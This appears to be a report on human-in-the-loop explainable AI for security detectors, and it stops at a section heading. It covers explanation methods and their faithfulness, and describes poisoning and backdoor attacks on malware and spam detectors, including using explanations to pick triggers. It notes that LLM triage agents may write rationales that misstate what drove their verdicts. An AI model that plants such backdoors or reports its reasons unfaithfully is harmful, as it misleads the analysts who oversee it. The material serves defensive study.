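# Human-in-the-loop explainable AI in security: finding, investigating and repairing weaknesses in machine learning systems

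## What does it mean to put an analyst and an explanation in the loop?

In computer security, human-in-the-loop explainable AI means that a machine learning model predicts whether something is an attack, software shows a person the reasons for the prediction, and the person's corrections go back into the model. Most of these models are detectors, which learn from past examples to label files, emails, network traffic or source code, usually as malicious or benign. The explanation may be a list of the parts of the input that most affected the label, a description of what would have to change to get a different label, or, in recent products, a few sentences of prose.

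The term "human in the loop" applies well beyond security. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning*, use it for any method that brings human knowledge into building a model. They sort these methods by whether people take part in preparing and labelling the data, in training, or in a separate system around the model. Security adds an adversary, who also studies the detector and wants it to fail.

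### The people around a detector

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to signs of attack. Its analysts do alert triage: they decide whether each alert is a real attack, a harmless event or a case for deeper investigation. They usually face more alerts than they can examine carefully. After an incident, a forensic investigator reconstructs what happened from logs, files and whatever the detectors recorded at the time. Both the analysts and the investigator rely on an engineer to train the detectors and keep them working.

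These people need reasons for different purposes. An analyst has minutes to decide whether to act. An investigator may have to defend a conclusion in court. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK* (short for systematisation of knowledge, a type of structured review) that courts accept a model's output as evidence only if a forensic analyst can justify its relevance to the case. The engineer wants to know whether the detector learned the right thing.

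Nadeem and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers, chose 75 to classify, and divided the audiences for explanations into model users, model designers and adversaries. Analysts and investigators are users, and the engineer is a designer. Six of the studies treated user and designer as the same person, and 17 did not specify whom the explanation was for. The distinction matters because users and designers often work in different departments or even different companies, and an explanation has to reach both to make a loop. For example, an analyst who notices that the detector keeps flagging the payroll system cannot retrain the detector, and the engineer who could retrain it never sees the payroll alerts.

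### Flaws in software and weaknesses in models

"Vulnerability" has two meanings in this field. Usually it means a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit, and some detectors look for such flaws in source code. But a detector can also be vulnerable because of what it learned or failed to learn, and nobody would discover that by reading the program that runs it. This report uses "flaw" for a fault in ordinary software and "weakness" for a fault in the machine learning system, and it is mainly about weaknesses.

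*UntrustVul* (Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct prediction with a misleading explanation. A short function opens a file without checking whether the filename is a link to another file, which is a known type of flaw. LineVul, a detector of vulnerable functions, correctly labelled the function vulnerable with nearly 100% confidence. But the explanation gave only 8% of the weight to the line that opens the file, and 27%, 19% and 18% to three lines unrelated to the flaw. A developer who followed the explanation could have patched the wrong code and left the flaw in place.

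Confidence gives no warning of this. Across four detectors, Tung and colleagues compared the model's confidence with the overlap between the highlighted lines and the truly flawed ones, and found correlations between −0.19 and 0.11, which is close to no relation at all. (The highlighting itself comes from one particular explanation method, and how well such methods reflect what a model computed is a separate problem.)

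Code detectors of this sort often depend on spurious features, patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with the attack or flaw. Nadeem and colleagues found a clearer case in network traffic. They trained a detector on CTU-13, a public dataset that includes traffic from virtual machines infected with real malware. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of malicious connections it caught and the share of benign ones it let pass, was 86.4%. But the explanations showed that it relied heavily on the time at which a connection began and on its source port, a number that the operating system typically assigns arbitrarily. Neither should indicate whether a connection is malicious. The detector had learned when the malware was running in the laboratory. When the researchers moved the start time of one benign connection back by four weeks and changed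 nothing else, the detector's prediction went from malicious with 65% probability to benign with 94% probability.

Spurious features arise by accident, but in evasion an attacker deliberately alters an input so that a trained detector misclassifies it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes a case from a commercial detector of phishing webpages that passes its uncertain verdicts to human analysts. Among 4,600 uncertain samples, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool the model. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images, without any sophisticated optimisation. Those 100 pages reached analysts, but any page that the detector confidently passed as harmless would not have been in the sample.

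In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. In an early attack from 2008, Nelson and colleagues wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. A spam filter trained on these messages came to associate the ordinary words with spam and began to block legitimate mail, which can make people stop using the filter.

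A backdoor, or trojan, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Malware detectors are vulnerable because their makers collect training samples from shared platforms where anyone can submit files. An attacker submits harmless files that contain the trigger, antivirus tools correctly label them benign, and the detector learns to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is benign. Malware with the same trigger then gets through. NIST describes attacks of this kind by Severi and colleagues on detectors for Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. Explanations need guarding too, because they can help an attacker choose the trigger. Severi's team chose theirs using the same sort of explanation method that a defender would use, and according to Nadeem and colleagues, this made the attack up to three times as successful as a simpler search without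 explanations.

Drift is a change in the data after training, and it can make a model less accurate without any attack. A malware detector that did well on last year's samples does worse on this year's. CADE, a tool included in the review by Nadeem and colleagues, is meant to explain this decline by identifying which features of the new samples differ most from the training data. The usual remedy is to retrain on new data, but an attacker can poison that data. NIST gives the example of detectors that monitor industrial plants. Operators often retrain them on data from the running plant as its normal signals shift, so an attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to ignore the real attack later.

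### The proposal by Nguyen and Choo

The name for this approach comes from *Human-in-the-Loop XAI-enabled Vulnerability Detection, Investigation, and Mitigation* (2021), a three-page paper by Tien N. Nguyen, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, and Kim-Kwang Raymond Choo, a security researcher at the University of Texas at San Antonio. XAI stands for explainable AI, and Nguyen and Choo abbreviate the system to HXAI-VDIM. The paper appeared in November 2021 in the proceedings of a conference on automated software engineering, where they had a two-minute slot among the late-breaking results.

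They argue for putting the security analyst or forensic investigator inside the loop, rather than leaving hard security problems to a model's output. Explanations would "amplify human intelligence" in both "proactive and reactive processes". Proactive work probably means looking for vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them, and reactive work investigating an incident afterwards, since these match the two professions they name. The person and the machine would communicate through security visualisation, meaning pictures of the data and of the model's reasons. In each iteration, the analyst would guide the system, which would return a refined solution for the analyst to examine.

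Nguyen and Choo call this a conceptual framework, which is fair, since their abstract states a goal and reports no experiment. The abstract also refers to security vulnerabilities in general, without distinguishing software flaws from weaknesses in the model, so applying the framework to the detector's own weaknesses goes beyond what they wrote. When Choo presented the system at Swinburne University in Australia in December 2022, the talk was announced as a discussion of its design, in nearly the same words as the year before. No evaluation of HXAI-VDIM appears to have followed. Other researchers have cited the paper (one library record lists 17 citations), but evidence on whether this kind of loop works has to come from other people's systems.

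### One phishing email through the loop

Microsoft sells a product, the Security Alert Triage Agent, that carries out much of this loop. It is an LLM agent, a large language model that gathers evidence with tools over several steps and then reports or acts. One of its jobs is to handle emails that employees report as suspicious. The email below and the analyst's discoveries are invented, but the agent's part follows Microsoft's documentation.

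Suppose an employee reports a message about enrolling in a health plan. The message appears to come from the company's benefits provider, but the sender's domain is a near copy of the real one.

1. The model gives a verdict. The agent examines the message, wrongly decides that it is harmless, classifies the alert as a false positive and closes it. Had it decided that the message was malicious, the incident would have stayed open for an analyst.
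2. An explanation appears. The incident page shows the agent's reasons in plain language with the evidence it used, and a diagram of the steps it took. Here the reasons might be that the wording resembles normal benefits mail and that the link leads to no known malicious site.
3. A person tests the explanation against other evidence. An analyst who opens the incident knows something the agent did not, that the provider only ever writes from one address. The mail logs show that 40 other employees received the same message.
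4. The person decides the case. The analyst changes the classification to a true positive, removes the message from the other mailboxes and resets the password of anyone who followed the link.
5. The person records the fault. The form for changing a classification asks for the reason, and the analyst writes that any email claiming to be from the benefits provider must come from the provider's own domain. So far this is only an entry in an audit log.
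6. Someone changes the model. If the analyst chooses to teach the agent, software turns the comment into a "lesson", shows the analyst a preview, and checks that the lesson is relevant and does not conflict with earlier ones. The agent then keeps it in memory and uses it as evidence when a similar email arrives. An administrator can reject it later.
7. Someone retests the model. The thing to find out is whether the lesson catches other near copies of the domain, and whether it now condemns genuine mail, say because the provider has started to send from a second address. That calls for a run over old emails with known answers. Microsoft describes the preview and the conflict check, but no such run.

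The third step matters most, and people do it unevenly. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of how people and language models look for software flaws, describes a good analyst as one who forms a hypothesis, follows it through the program and abandons it when the program behaves otherwise. It also notes that analysts frequently skip the check when a finding "feels right". The benefits example was harder still because the agent had already closed the alert. Somebody had to reopen it before the loop could begin, and nobody has an obvious reason to reopen a case when the attack was missed.

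An older type of detector has no memory to write a lesson into, so in the sixth step the engineer removes a feature or corrects the training data, then retrains the model. When Nadeem and colleagues removed start time and source port from their traffic detector and retrained it, its balanced accuracy fell from 86.4% to 74.4%. The same change lowered a small decision tree's score from 83.6% to 58.1%, where guessing would score 50%. They consider the fall an improvement, arguing that the lost accuracy would never have carried over to a real network. That seems right for a feature as meaningless as the start time. But the scores before and after the change all come from CTU-13, and only a test on traffic from elsewhere could show that the repaired detector catches more attacks.

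### Measuring whether the loop works

The argument for putting an analyst and an explanation in the loop rests on three separate claims: that explanations help people find weaknesses they would otherwise miss, that these findings lead to repairs, and that analysts who see explanations make better decisions on live cases. Any one could be true even if the others are false. For example, an engineer can find a spurious feature without improving any analyst's decisions. Similarly, if an analyst overrules a bad verdict but nobody reads the comment they leave, the decision improves without leading to a repair.

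A security team ultimately wants to prevent attacks. Prevented attacks are hard to count because the count depends on what would have happened otherwise, so it is more practical to measure missed attacks (false negatives), false alarms and the time a case takes. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute. Of the roughly 66 million connections in CTU-13, 2.3% are malicious, so a detector that called everything benign would be 97.7% accurate and miss every attack. A detector that wrongly flagged just 1% of the benign connections would raise about 650,000 false alarms. Both error rates have to be very low at once, which NIST lists among the particular difficulties of using machine learning to spot unusual activity.

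Trust and satisfaction are a different sort of measure. Microsoft says that its agent explains its classifications to help analysts "gain trust" in its decisions, but in the benefits example, an analyst who trusted the agent more would have left the alert closed. Trust is worth having to the extent that the verdicts deserve it, which a questionnaire about trust doesn't measure. Speed has a similar problem, since mean time to triage, one of the figures on the agent's dashboard, would be very short in a SOC where nobody checked anything.

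Only 14% of the works that Nadeem and colleagues reviewed included a user study, and the median study had eight participants. With so few people, ordinary differences between analysts could easily hide a real but moderate drop in missed attacks.

A SOC that installs a product like Microsoft's gets a new model, automatic closing of harmless alerts, collected evidence and written explanations all at once. If its analysts then miss fewer attacks, the explanations may not have contributed. To test whether they did, a researcher has to give comparable analysts the same cases in the same order, with the same verdicts and supporting evidence, and show the explanations to only some of them.

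## How do the explanation methods work, and how faithful are they?

A detector receives an input as a set of features, which are measured properties such as the age of a sender's domain or the number of links in an email. It turns them into a score, such as a 90% probability of phishing. Most explanation methods describe how that score depends on the features. Faithfulness is the degree to which the description matches what the model computed, and how sensible the description looks is a poor guide to it. The traffic detector in the previous section relied on when a connection began, so a faithful explanation of it looks absurd, while one that listed only well-known signs of malware would look more sensible but be wrong.

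### Models that people can read directly

Some models need no separate explanation because their own calculations show how they reach a verdict, which makes the explanation faithful by construction. A small decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sender's domain is less than a month old, and the answers for a given email fully explain its verdict. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone can see what each feature contributed.

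However, these models are readable only if they are small and their features are meaningful. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that nobody can be expected to follow a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of features matter. Nadeem and colleagues found security studies that had replaced the feature names with integers, which makes a readable model opaque. Small models can also be less accurate. On the CTU-13 traffic data, the small tree came within three percentage points of the opaque detector, but *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023) notes that deep neural networks often do better on raw material like system logs. Most of the research is therefore about explaining models that nobody can read.

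### A simple imitation of the model: LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2016, builds a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one. The surrogate only has to imitate it well near one input. LIME works with any detector because it only needs to submit inputs and read the scores. For a suspicious email, it proceeds as follows.

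1. The software makes thousands of copies of the email, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. The detector scores every copy.
3. Each copy receives a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. The software fits a linear model to the weighted scores, using only a handful of words. The coefficients of those words are the explanation.

The method looks for the simple model that solves

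$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\; L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the detector, $g$ is a candidate from the set $G$ of simple models, and $\pi_x$ measures closeness to the input $x$. $L$ is the local misfit, the weighted sum of squared differences between the scores of $f$ and $g$ on the altered copies. The term $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. In the original version for text, it rules out any explanation with more than a fixed number of words.

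Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism, with 94% accuracy on messages outside its training set. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

LIME has limits that its inventors acknowledged. If the detector's behaviour curves sharply even close to the input, no linear approximation of it is faithful. An explanation built from the presence or absence of words cannot express a pattern in their order. Someone also has to choose the neighbourhood's width, and different widths can give different coefficients.

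### Sharing out the score: SHAP

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the detector's score as the payout. A feature's share is the amount it adds to the score when it joins the other features, averaged over every order in which the features could join:

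$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a group of features that does not include feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose a phishing detector has two features: A, a request for a password, and B, a sender domain registered last week. Its score is 0.10 with neither, 0.40 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.90 with both. Adding A first raises the score by 0.30, from 0.10 to 0.40. Adding it after B raises the score by 0.70, from 0.20 to 0.90. A's share is the average of these increases, 0.50. For B, the increases are 0.10 and 0.50, so its share is 0.30. The two shares add up to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

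But A on its own adds only 0.30, and B on its own only 0.10. The other 0.40, half of the whole rise, appears only when the two occur together. SHAP splits it equally and gives no sign of having done so. A detector in which the features have nothing to do with each other can have the same SHAP values:

| Features present | Score of the detector above | Score of a detector with no joint effect |
|---|---|---|
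| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A alone | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B alone | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| SHAP value of A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SHAP value of B | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The difference matters to an attacker. Say that both detectors block anything above 0.50, and the attacker starts to send from an old domain, which removes B. The score falls to 0.40 on the detector with the joint effect, and the email gets through. On the other detector it falls to 0.60, and the email is still blocked. An engineer who looked only at the SHAP values could not tell which detector had this weakness. (Some versions of SHAP report joint effects separately, but the usual bar chart leaves them out.)

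SHAP is popular largely because of a theorem. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only SHAP's rule has three desirable properties: the numbers sum to the score, absent features receive zero, and a feature's number never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem takes $v$, the score for each subset of features, as given. Someone still has to decide what the score is "when only some features are present", and that decision changes the numbers the features receive.

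The exact calculation also needs a score for every possible group of features, and 20 features form over a million groups. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, samples only some of the groups and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does.

### Methods that look inside the network

LIME and Kernel SHAP treat the detector as a sealed box. If the detector is a neural network and the analyst's software has access to its internals, it can use gradients instead. A gradient measures how fast the score changes as a feature changes slightly. Integrated Gradients starts from a reference input $x'$, often all zeros, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way:

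$$r_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) work backwards through a network's layers to divide its output score among the inputs. DeepLIFT does this relative to a reference input. Both methods are fast and give the same result every time for the same input, but they need access to the network's internals, which customers of commercial products rarely have.

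### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation shows how the input would have to change for the model to reach a different verdict. Software usually finds one by searching for the nearest input that receives a different verdict. Bhusal and colleagues tried one such tool, DeepAID, on a model that learns the normal order of events in system logs and raises an alarm when the next event is unexpected. In one alarm, the unexpected event was an exception in a process called PktResponder. DeepAID replaced it with "Verification succeeded", and the model then classified the sequence as normal. An analyst can read this explanation in seconds and see which line of the log to check.

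A verdict usually has many counterfactuals, and which one is nearest depends on how the software measures distance. A counterfactual may also require a change that neither an attacker nor a harmless user could make. Its faithfulness is easy to check by submitting the altered input and seeing whether the verdict changes. But this confirms only one way of changing the verdict, and the detector may depend on many other things.

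Explanation by similar cases shows the analyst earlier inputs that resemble the current one, with their labels, such as three old emails that turned out to be phishing. Some detectors classify an input by its nearest neighbours in the training data, so those neighbours are the basis of the verdict. For any other detector, the explanation software needs its own measure of similarity. If it matches emails by wording but the detector relies on the sender's domain, the old cases may help the analyst decide but do little to explain the model.

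### Why security data are difficult

Both LIME and SHAP work by altering the input, and altering security data often produces records that could not exist. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from network traffic. The largest packet in a connection cannot be smaller than the average packet, and a connection that does not use TCP cannot have TCP flags set. A method that changes one feature at a time constantly breaks such rules. The detector still scores the resulting records, but it was never trained on records like them, so the scores may be close to arbitrary.

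El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if an explanation method submits only records that obey the rules, two detectors that respond identically to all such records receive the same explanation. If the method submits records that break the rules, two detectors could behave identically on every connection that might occur and still receive different explanations.

The features of a file can also depend on one another. Malware authors often pack a program, which means compressing or encrypting its code to hide it. Packing changes the frequency of each byte, the randomness of the bytes and the readable text in the file together. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) show in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that such dependence causes problems for both common versions of SHAP. A detector needs a value for every feature, so SHAP has to replace the features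 it removes. Interventional SHAP uses values from other files picked at random, so the detector scores hybrids that no real program would resemble. Conditional SHAP uses values typical of files that match on the remaining features. This avoids most of the hybrids but can assign importance to a feature that the detector doesn't use.

For example, suppose that a detector uses only the randomness of a file's bytes. Its average score is 0.30, and it gives one file 0.90. That file also has an odd section name, which the detector ignores, but files with such names are usually packed and score 0.70 on average. Interventional SHAP attributes 0.60 to the randomness and zero to the name. Conditional SHAP attributes 0.40 to the randomness and 0.20 to the name, because someone who knew only the name would already expect a higher score. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. An engineer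 who wants to know which features the detector uses needs the interventional version, despite the hybrids. If packed files with that kind of name became rare, the name's conditional SHAP value could become negative even if the detector stayed the same.

Mohseni and colleagues also added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018, a public dataset of Windows programs. When they copied 20 features once each, the originals lost 49.5% of their SHAP credit, almost exactly the half that the theory predicts, while the detector's accuracy stayed the same. They describe the detector as fixed, but a detector built from decision trees can only use features it was trained on. They must therefore have retrained it with the copies, and some of the credit may have moved because the new trees actually used them. Either way, if several features record the same fact, each can look unimportant to someone reading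 the chart even when that fact decides the verdict.

Program code adds two more difficulties. Deleting an instruction can stop the program from working, and programs are long. One Android app in a standard test set has 530,000 features.

Guo and colleagues designed LEMNA in 2018 with data like these in mind. It scores altered copies, as LIME does, but fits a weighted mixture of several linear models instead of one:

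$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\pi_j(\beta_j\cdot x+\epsilon_j)$$

Each $\beta_j$ is the set of coefficients of one linear model, $\pi_j$ is its weight and $\epsilon_j$ is random noise. The mixture can follow a curved boundary that a single linear model would miss. LEMNA also uses a penalty called the fused lasso to push neighbouring features towards similar coefficients, so that instructions in the same stretch of code get similar importance. LEMNA was a sensible response to dependent features and long sequences, but it did less about altered inputs that stop working, because it still has to alter inputs.

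### Six tests of an explanation

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) set out the tests that later security research has built on.

- Descriptive accuracy: remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and see how far the score for the original verdict falls. A steep fall means that the explanation found features the detector really uses.
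- Sparsity: check whether most features receive a value near zero, since an analyst can only look at a few.
- Completeness: check that the method returns a meaningful explanation for every possible input. An attacker could exploit any kind of file for which it returns nothing.
- Stability: run the method several times on the same input and compare the top features.
- Efficiency: measure whether the explanation arrives fast enough not to hold up the analyst's work.
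- Robustness: ask whether an attacker can alter an input so that the explanation no longer reflects the verdict.

Only descriptive accuracy measures faithfulness directly. Warnecke and colleagues applied the tests to six explanation methods on four neural networks. Two of the networks detected Android malware, one detected malicious PDF files and one detected flaws in source code. The averages were as follows:

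| Method | Needs the network's internals | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | Yes | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| Plain gradients | Yes | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LIME | No | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 |
| LEMNA | No | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
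| SHAP | No | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

Descriptive accuracy is measured as the area under the curve of the score that remains as the top-ranked features are removed, so lower is better. Integrated Gradients and LRP performed best overall. Among the methods that need no access to the network, Warnecke and colleagues recommend LIME. The methods differed most on the Android detector that reads raw instructions, where removing the features that SHAP ranked highest barely changed the score (0.966, against 0.499 for Integrated Gradients). On the detector of source-code flaws, LIME did as well as Integrated Gradients.

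LEMNA did poorly at the task it was designed for. On one piece of Android malware, LRP marked 14 instructions as relevant and LEMNA marked 2,048. LEMNA probably marked so many because its penalty pushes neighbouring instructions towards similar relevance scores, which spreads relevance over whole stretches of code. It also took about an hour to explain the longest app. However, Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA from the published description, so their implementation or its settings could explain some of the poor performance.

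Completeness was a serious problem for LIME, LEMNA and SHAP, which can only fit an explanation if some of the altered copies receive the opposite verdict. Deleting features from a malicious app often makes it look harmless, but deleting features from a harmless app hardly ever makes it look malicious. On the larger Android dataset, only 31% of the harmless apps had at least 5% of their copies receive the opposite verdict. SHAP explained one harmless app with a row of zeros. This is particularly bad for finding missed attacks, because the detector has judged those files harmless.

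### Later evaluations

The ranking has not held up. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, trained a neural network to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones, using real alerts from the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. They then explained its classifications of 2,000 alerts. Their main test of faithfulness replaces random groups of features and measures how well the change in the network's score correlates with the sum of those features' attributions, with 1 being perfect. DeepLIFT scored 0.76, LIME 0.42, SHAP 0.40 and Integrated Gradients 0.18.

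A second test in the same study checks whether the score moves steadily as features are added in order of importance. Integrated Gradients came second on this test, with 74% against DeepLIFT's 78%. It therefore ranked second or last on the same alerts, depending on how faithfulness was defined. Warnecke and colleagues had left DeepLIFT out of their comparison because it is closely related to Integrated Gradients.

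El-Mahmoud and colleagues found yet another ranking of the methods. They used four public traffic datasets and a test that replaces the top-ranked features with their averages. For a neural network, SHAP scored highest (0.63), followed by Integrated Gradients (0.57), DeepLIFT (0.51) and LIME (0.28). They then rebuilt each method to respect the rules of network traffic. SHAP's score hardly changed, DeepLIFT overtook Integrated Gradients, and LIME fell to −0.07. Across the three types of detector they tested, LIME's score changed sign in 5 of 12 comparisons.

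Replacing a feature with its average can itself create impossible traffic, so the test may be at fault rather than LIME. The result therefore doesn't establish that LIME only seemed faithful because it used impossible traffic. The same objection applies to Warnecke and colleagues, who removed features by setting them to zero for most of their detectors. Faithfulness scores of this kind are specific to one detector, one dataset and one way of removing features. I don't expect a published ranking to hold for a different SOC's detector, and the evidence so far suggests that it doesn't.

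Repeatability also depends on whether LIME respects the rules. In six of the 12 comparisons, ordinary LIME gave exactly the same top features on every run, while the version that respected the rules had an average overlap of only 0.575 between runs. A perfect stability score may therefore mean only that the method repeats the same artificial test.

*Extending XReason* (2025) compares LIME and SHAP with formal explanations, which are minimal sets of features that provably account for a prediction. On intrusion data, the average rank correlation with the formal explanation was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. The formal method ranks every feature in its set joint first and all the others joint second, so a method that ranks features one by one couldn't match it closely even if it were right about all of them. LIME's correlation ranged from −0.70 on some cases to 0.72 on others, which is more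 worrying than the low averages.

### Why sound methods disagree

Bhusal and colleagues ran seven attribution methods on the log alarm described above. Three gave the highest score to the first event in the sequence, the receipt of a block of data, while others counted that event as evidence against an alarm. Integrated Gradients, LIME and a method that removes one event at a time gave the highest score to the end of a process. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on a single neural network and found a rank correlation of −0.137, so knowing a feature's rank under one method was almost no help in predicting its rank under the other.

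Two explanation methods can rank the same features differently without a programming error in either. Suppose a detector gives a file a high score if it either contacts a known malicious address or contains a known exploit. One file does both, and it also has an odd timestamp that adds 0.05 to the score. A method that removes one feature at a time ranks the timestamp first, because removing only the address or only the exploit leaves the score unchanged. SHAP divides the credit between the address and the exploit and ranks the timestamp last. Both results are correct, because the first method measures the effect of removing a single feature, while SHAP averages each feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be added.

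Methods also differ in the reference they measure from, how large a region around the input they cover and, if they sample, which altered copies of the input they randomly draw. The way an engineer stores a feature can also change the explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested this with a fixed model that predicted people's incomes from census data. Patel rounded each person's age to the middle of a band and changed nothing else. Depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in SHAP values with no change in the prediction. The ranking of the features hardly changed, which is some reason to trust a SHAP ranking more than the exact values. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than SHAP, and in most conditions rounding changed LIME's value for age no more than rerunning LIME did.

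Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because methods with the same assumptions tend to agree whether or not those assumptions are right. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues gave Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT the same kind of reference input, the two methods' rankings correlated at over 0.91 on three of the four datasets.

When explanation methods disagree, asking an expert which explanation looks right is a poor way to choose between them. A malware specialist whom Bhusal and colleagues interviewed wanted to keep only the methods that ranked certain image features of a PDF at the top. That would be a reasonable way to judge a detector, but choosing an explanation method this way would mean discarding one that faithfully exposed a spurious feature.

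### Explanations that an attacker can influence

Warnecke and colleagues rated none of the six explanation methods as robust. They didn't test attacks of their own but based the rating on published ones. They note that these attacks need access to parts of the system and don't transfer easily to program code. Still, an adversary may be able to influence the explanation an analyst sees, sometimes without changing the verdict.

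Because explanations can be manipulated, they are better treated as leads than as evidence. If an explanation highlights a network address, the investigator can look for that address in the firewall's logs and base the conclusion on those logs. A second explanation method adds little if the same manipulation would fool both. Keeping the original file, the exact version of the model and the settings of the explanation method lets another expert repeat the calculation, which matters in a dispute, but getting the same result doesn't rule out manipulation.

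### Written rationales

A language model can explain its verdict in prose, as Microsoft's agent does when it closes an alert. LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all measure something about the detector, however imperfectly, but a language model generates its rationale word by word, like any other text, without measuring which parts of the email changed the verdict. Because the model has learned from human writing what a good reason for closing an alert looks like, it can produce one whether or not that reason affected the verdict.

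A rationale that the model writes after its verdict cannot have influenced that verdict, and may be no more than a plausible case for a decision already made. Reasoning written before the verdict can affect it, because the model uses that text as input when it produces the verdict, but the text may still leave out something that mattered more.

A rationale usually contains claims about the input and claims about the model, and the two need different checks. In the health-plan example from the previous section, the agent wrote that the email's link led to no known malicious site, which an analyst can look up. The agent also implied that it closed the alert for this reason. That could be false even if the link had a clean record, for example, if the verdict depended on the benefits provider's logo, which the rationale never mentioned.

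Changing the email and running the agent again tests the claim about the model. If removing a link with a bad record doesn't change the verdict, the stated reason probably had little effect on it. If removing the logo changes the verdict, the rationale left out something important. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so each version of the email needs several runs. The test can only catch omissions that somebody thought to look for. The agent's record of its tool calls helps a little because it shows which evidence the agent fetched, but it doesn't show how much that evidence affected the verdict.

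An unfaithful rationale is a bigger problem for an engineer than for an analyst. An analyst deciding what to do about one email can still benefit from a prose summary that gets the facts right, even if it misstates how the model reached its verdict. But if the rationale cites the email's links when the logo drove the verdict, an engineer who uses it to teach the model about links won't fix the weakness.

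## Do explanations help people find weaknesses in a model?

An engineer can find many of a detector's weaknesses without explanations, by running it on new data and counting the errors. This fails when none of the available data expose the weakness. Every example in a dataset may share the same recording error, or an attacker may have planted a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test data. Explanations are supposed to help in these cases by showing the engineer problems that don't show up in the test scores.

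Security researchers have paid fairly little attention to using explanations to find weaknesses in models. In the review by Nadeem and colleagues, 58% of the studies used explanations to help analysts and other users make decisions, while only 22.3% supported the people who design the models. The best evidence on flawed datasets comes from studies of network attack detectors, and most of the evidence on planted faults comes from studies of image classifiers and language models.

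### From a detector to a small decision tree

LIME and SHAP usually explain one decision at a time, so an engineer might have to read hundreds of explanations to notice a general pattern in a detector's behaviour. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool that imitates the whole detector with a single decision tree.

1. The detector labels its own training data. Trustee learns from these labels rather than the true ones, because the tree should copy the detector's mistakes too.
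2. Trustee draws a random sample of the data (30% is the suggested starting point), trains a tree on part of it and tests the tree on the rest.
3. Wherever the tree and the detector disagree, Trustee adds the case to the data again with the detector's label, so that later trees get more practice on it.
4. After about 50 rounds, Trustee keeps the tree that matches the detector best.
5. It cuts this tree down to the few branches that handle the most cases, typically ten.
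6. It repeats the whole procedure about ten times and outputs the tree that agrees most often with the others.

The fifth step makes the result readable, which is necessary because the full tree for one detector had 899 nodes. The sixth step guards against an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues ran the procedure 50 times without this step, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the rest only about 80% of the time.

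The tree comes with a "trust report" that gives the number of cases on each branch and the range of values for each important feature. It also shows what happens when the engineer removes the most important features and retrains the detector. If the accuracy hardly changes, the detector has probably found other spurious features. A person who knows networks still has to judge whether the tree's questions make sense, and Jacobs and colleagues warn that a sensible-looking tree doesn't prove that the detector is sound.

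### Shortcuts in four published detectors

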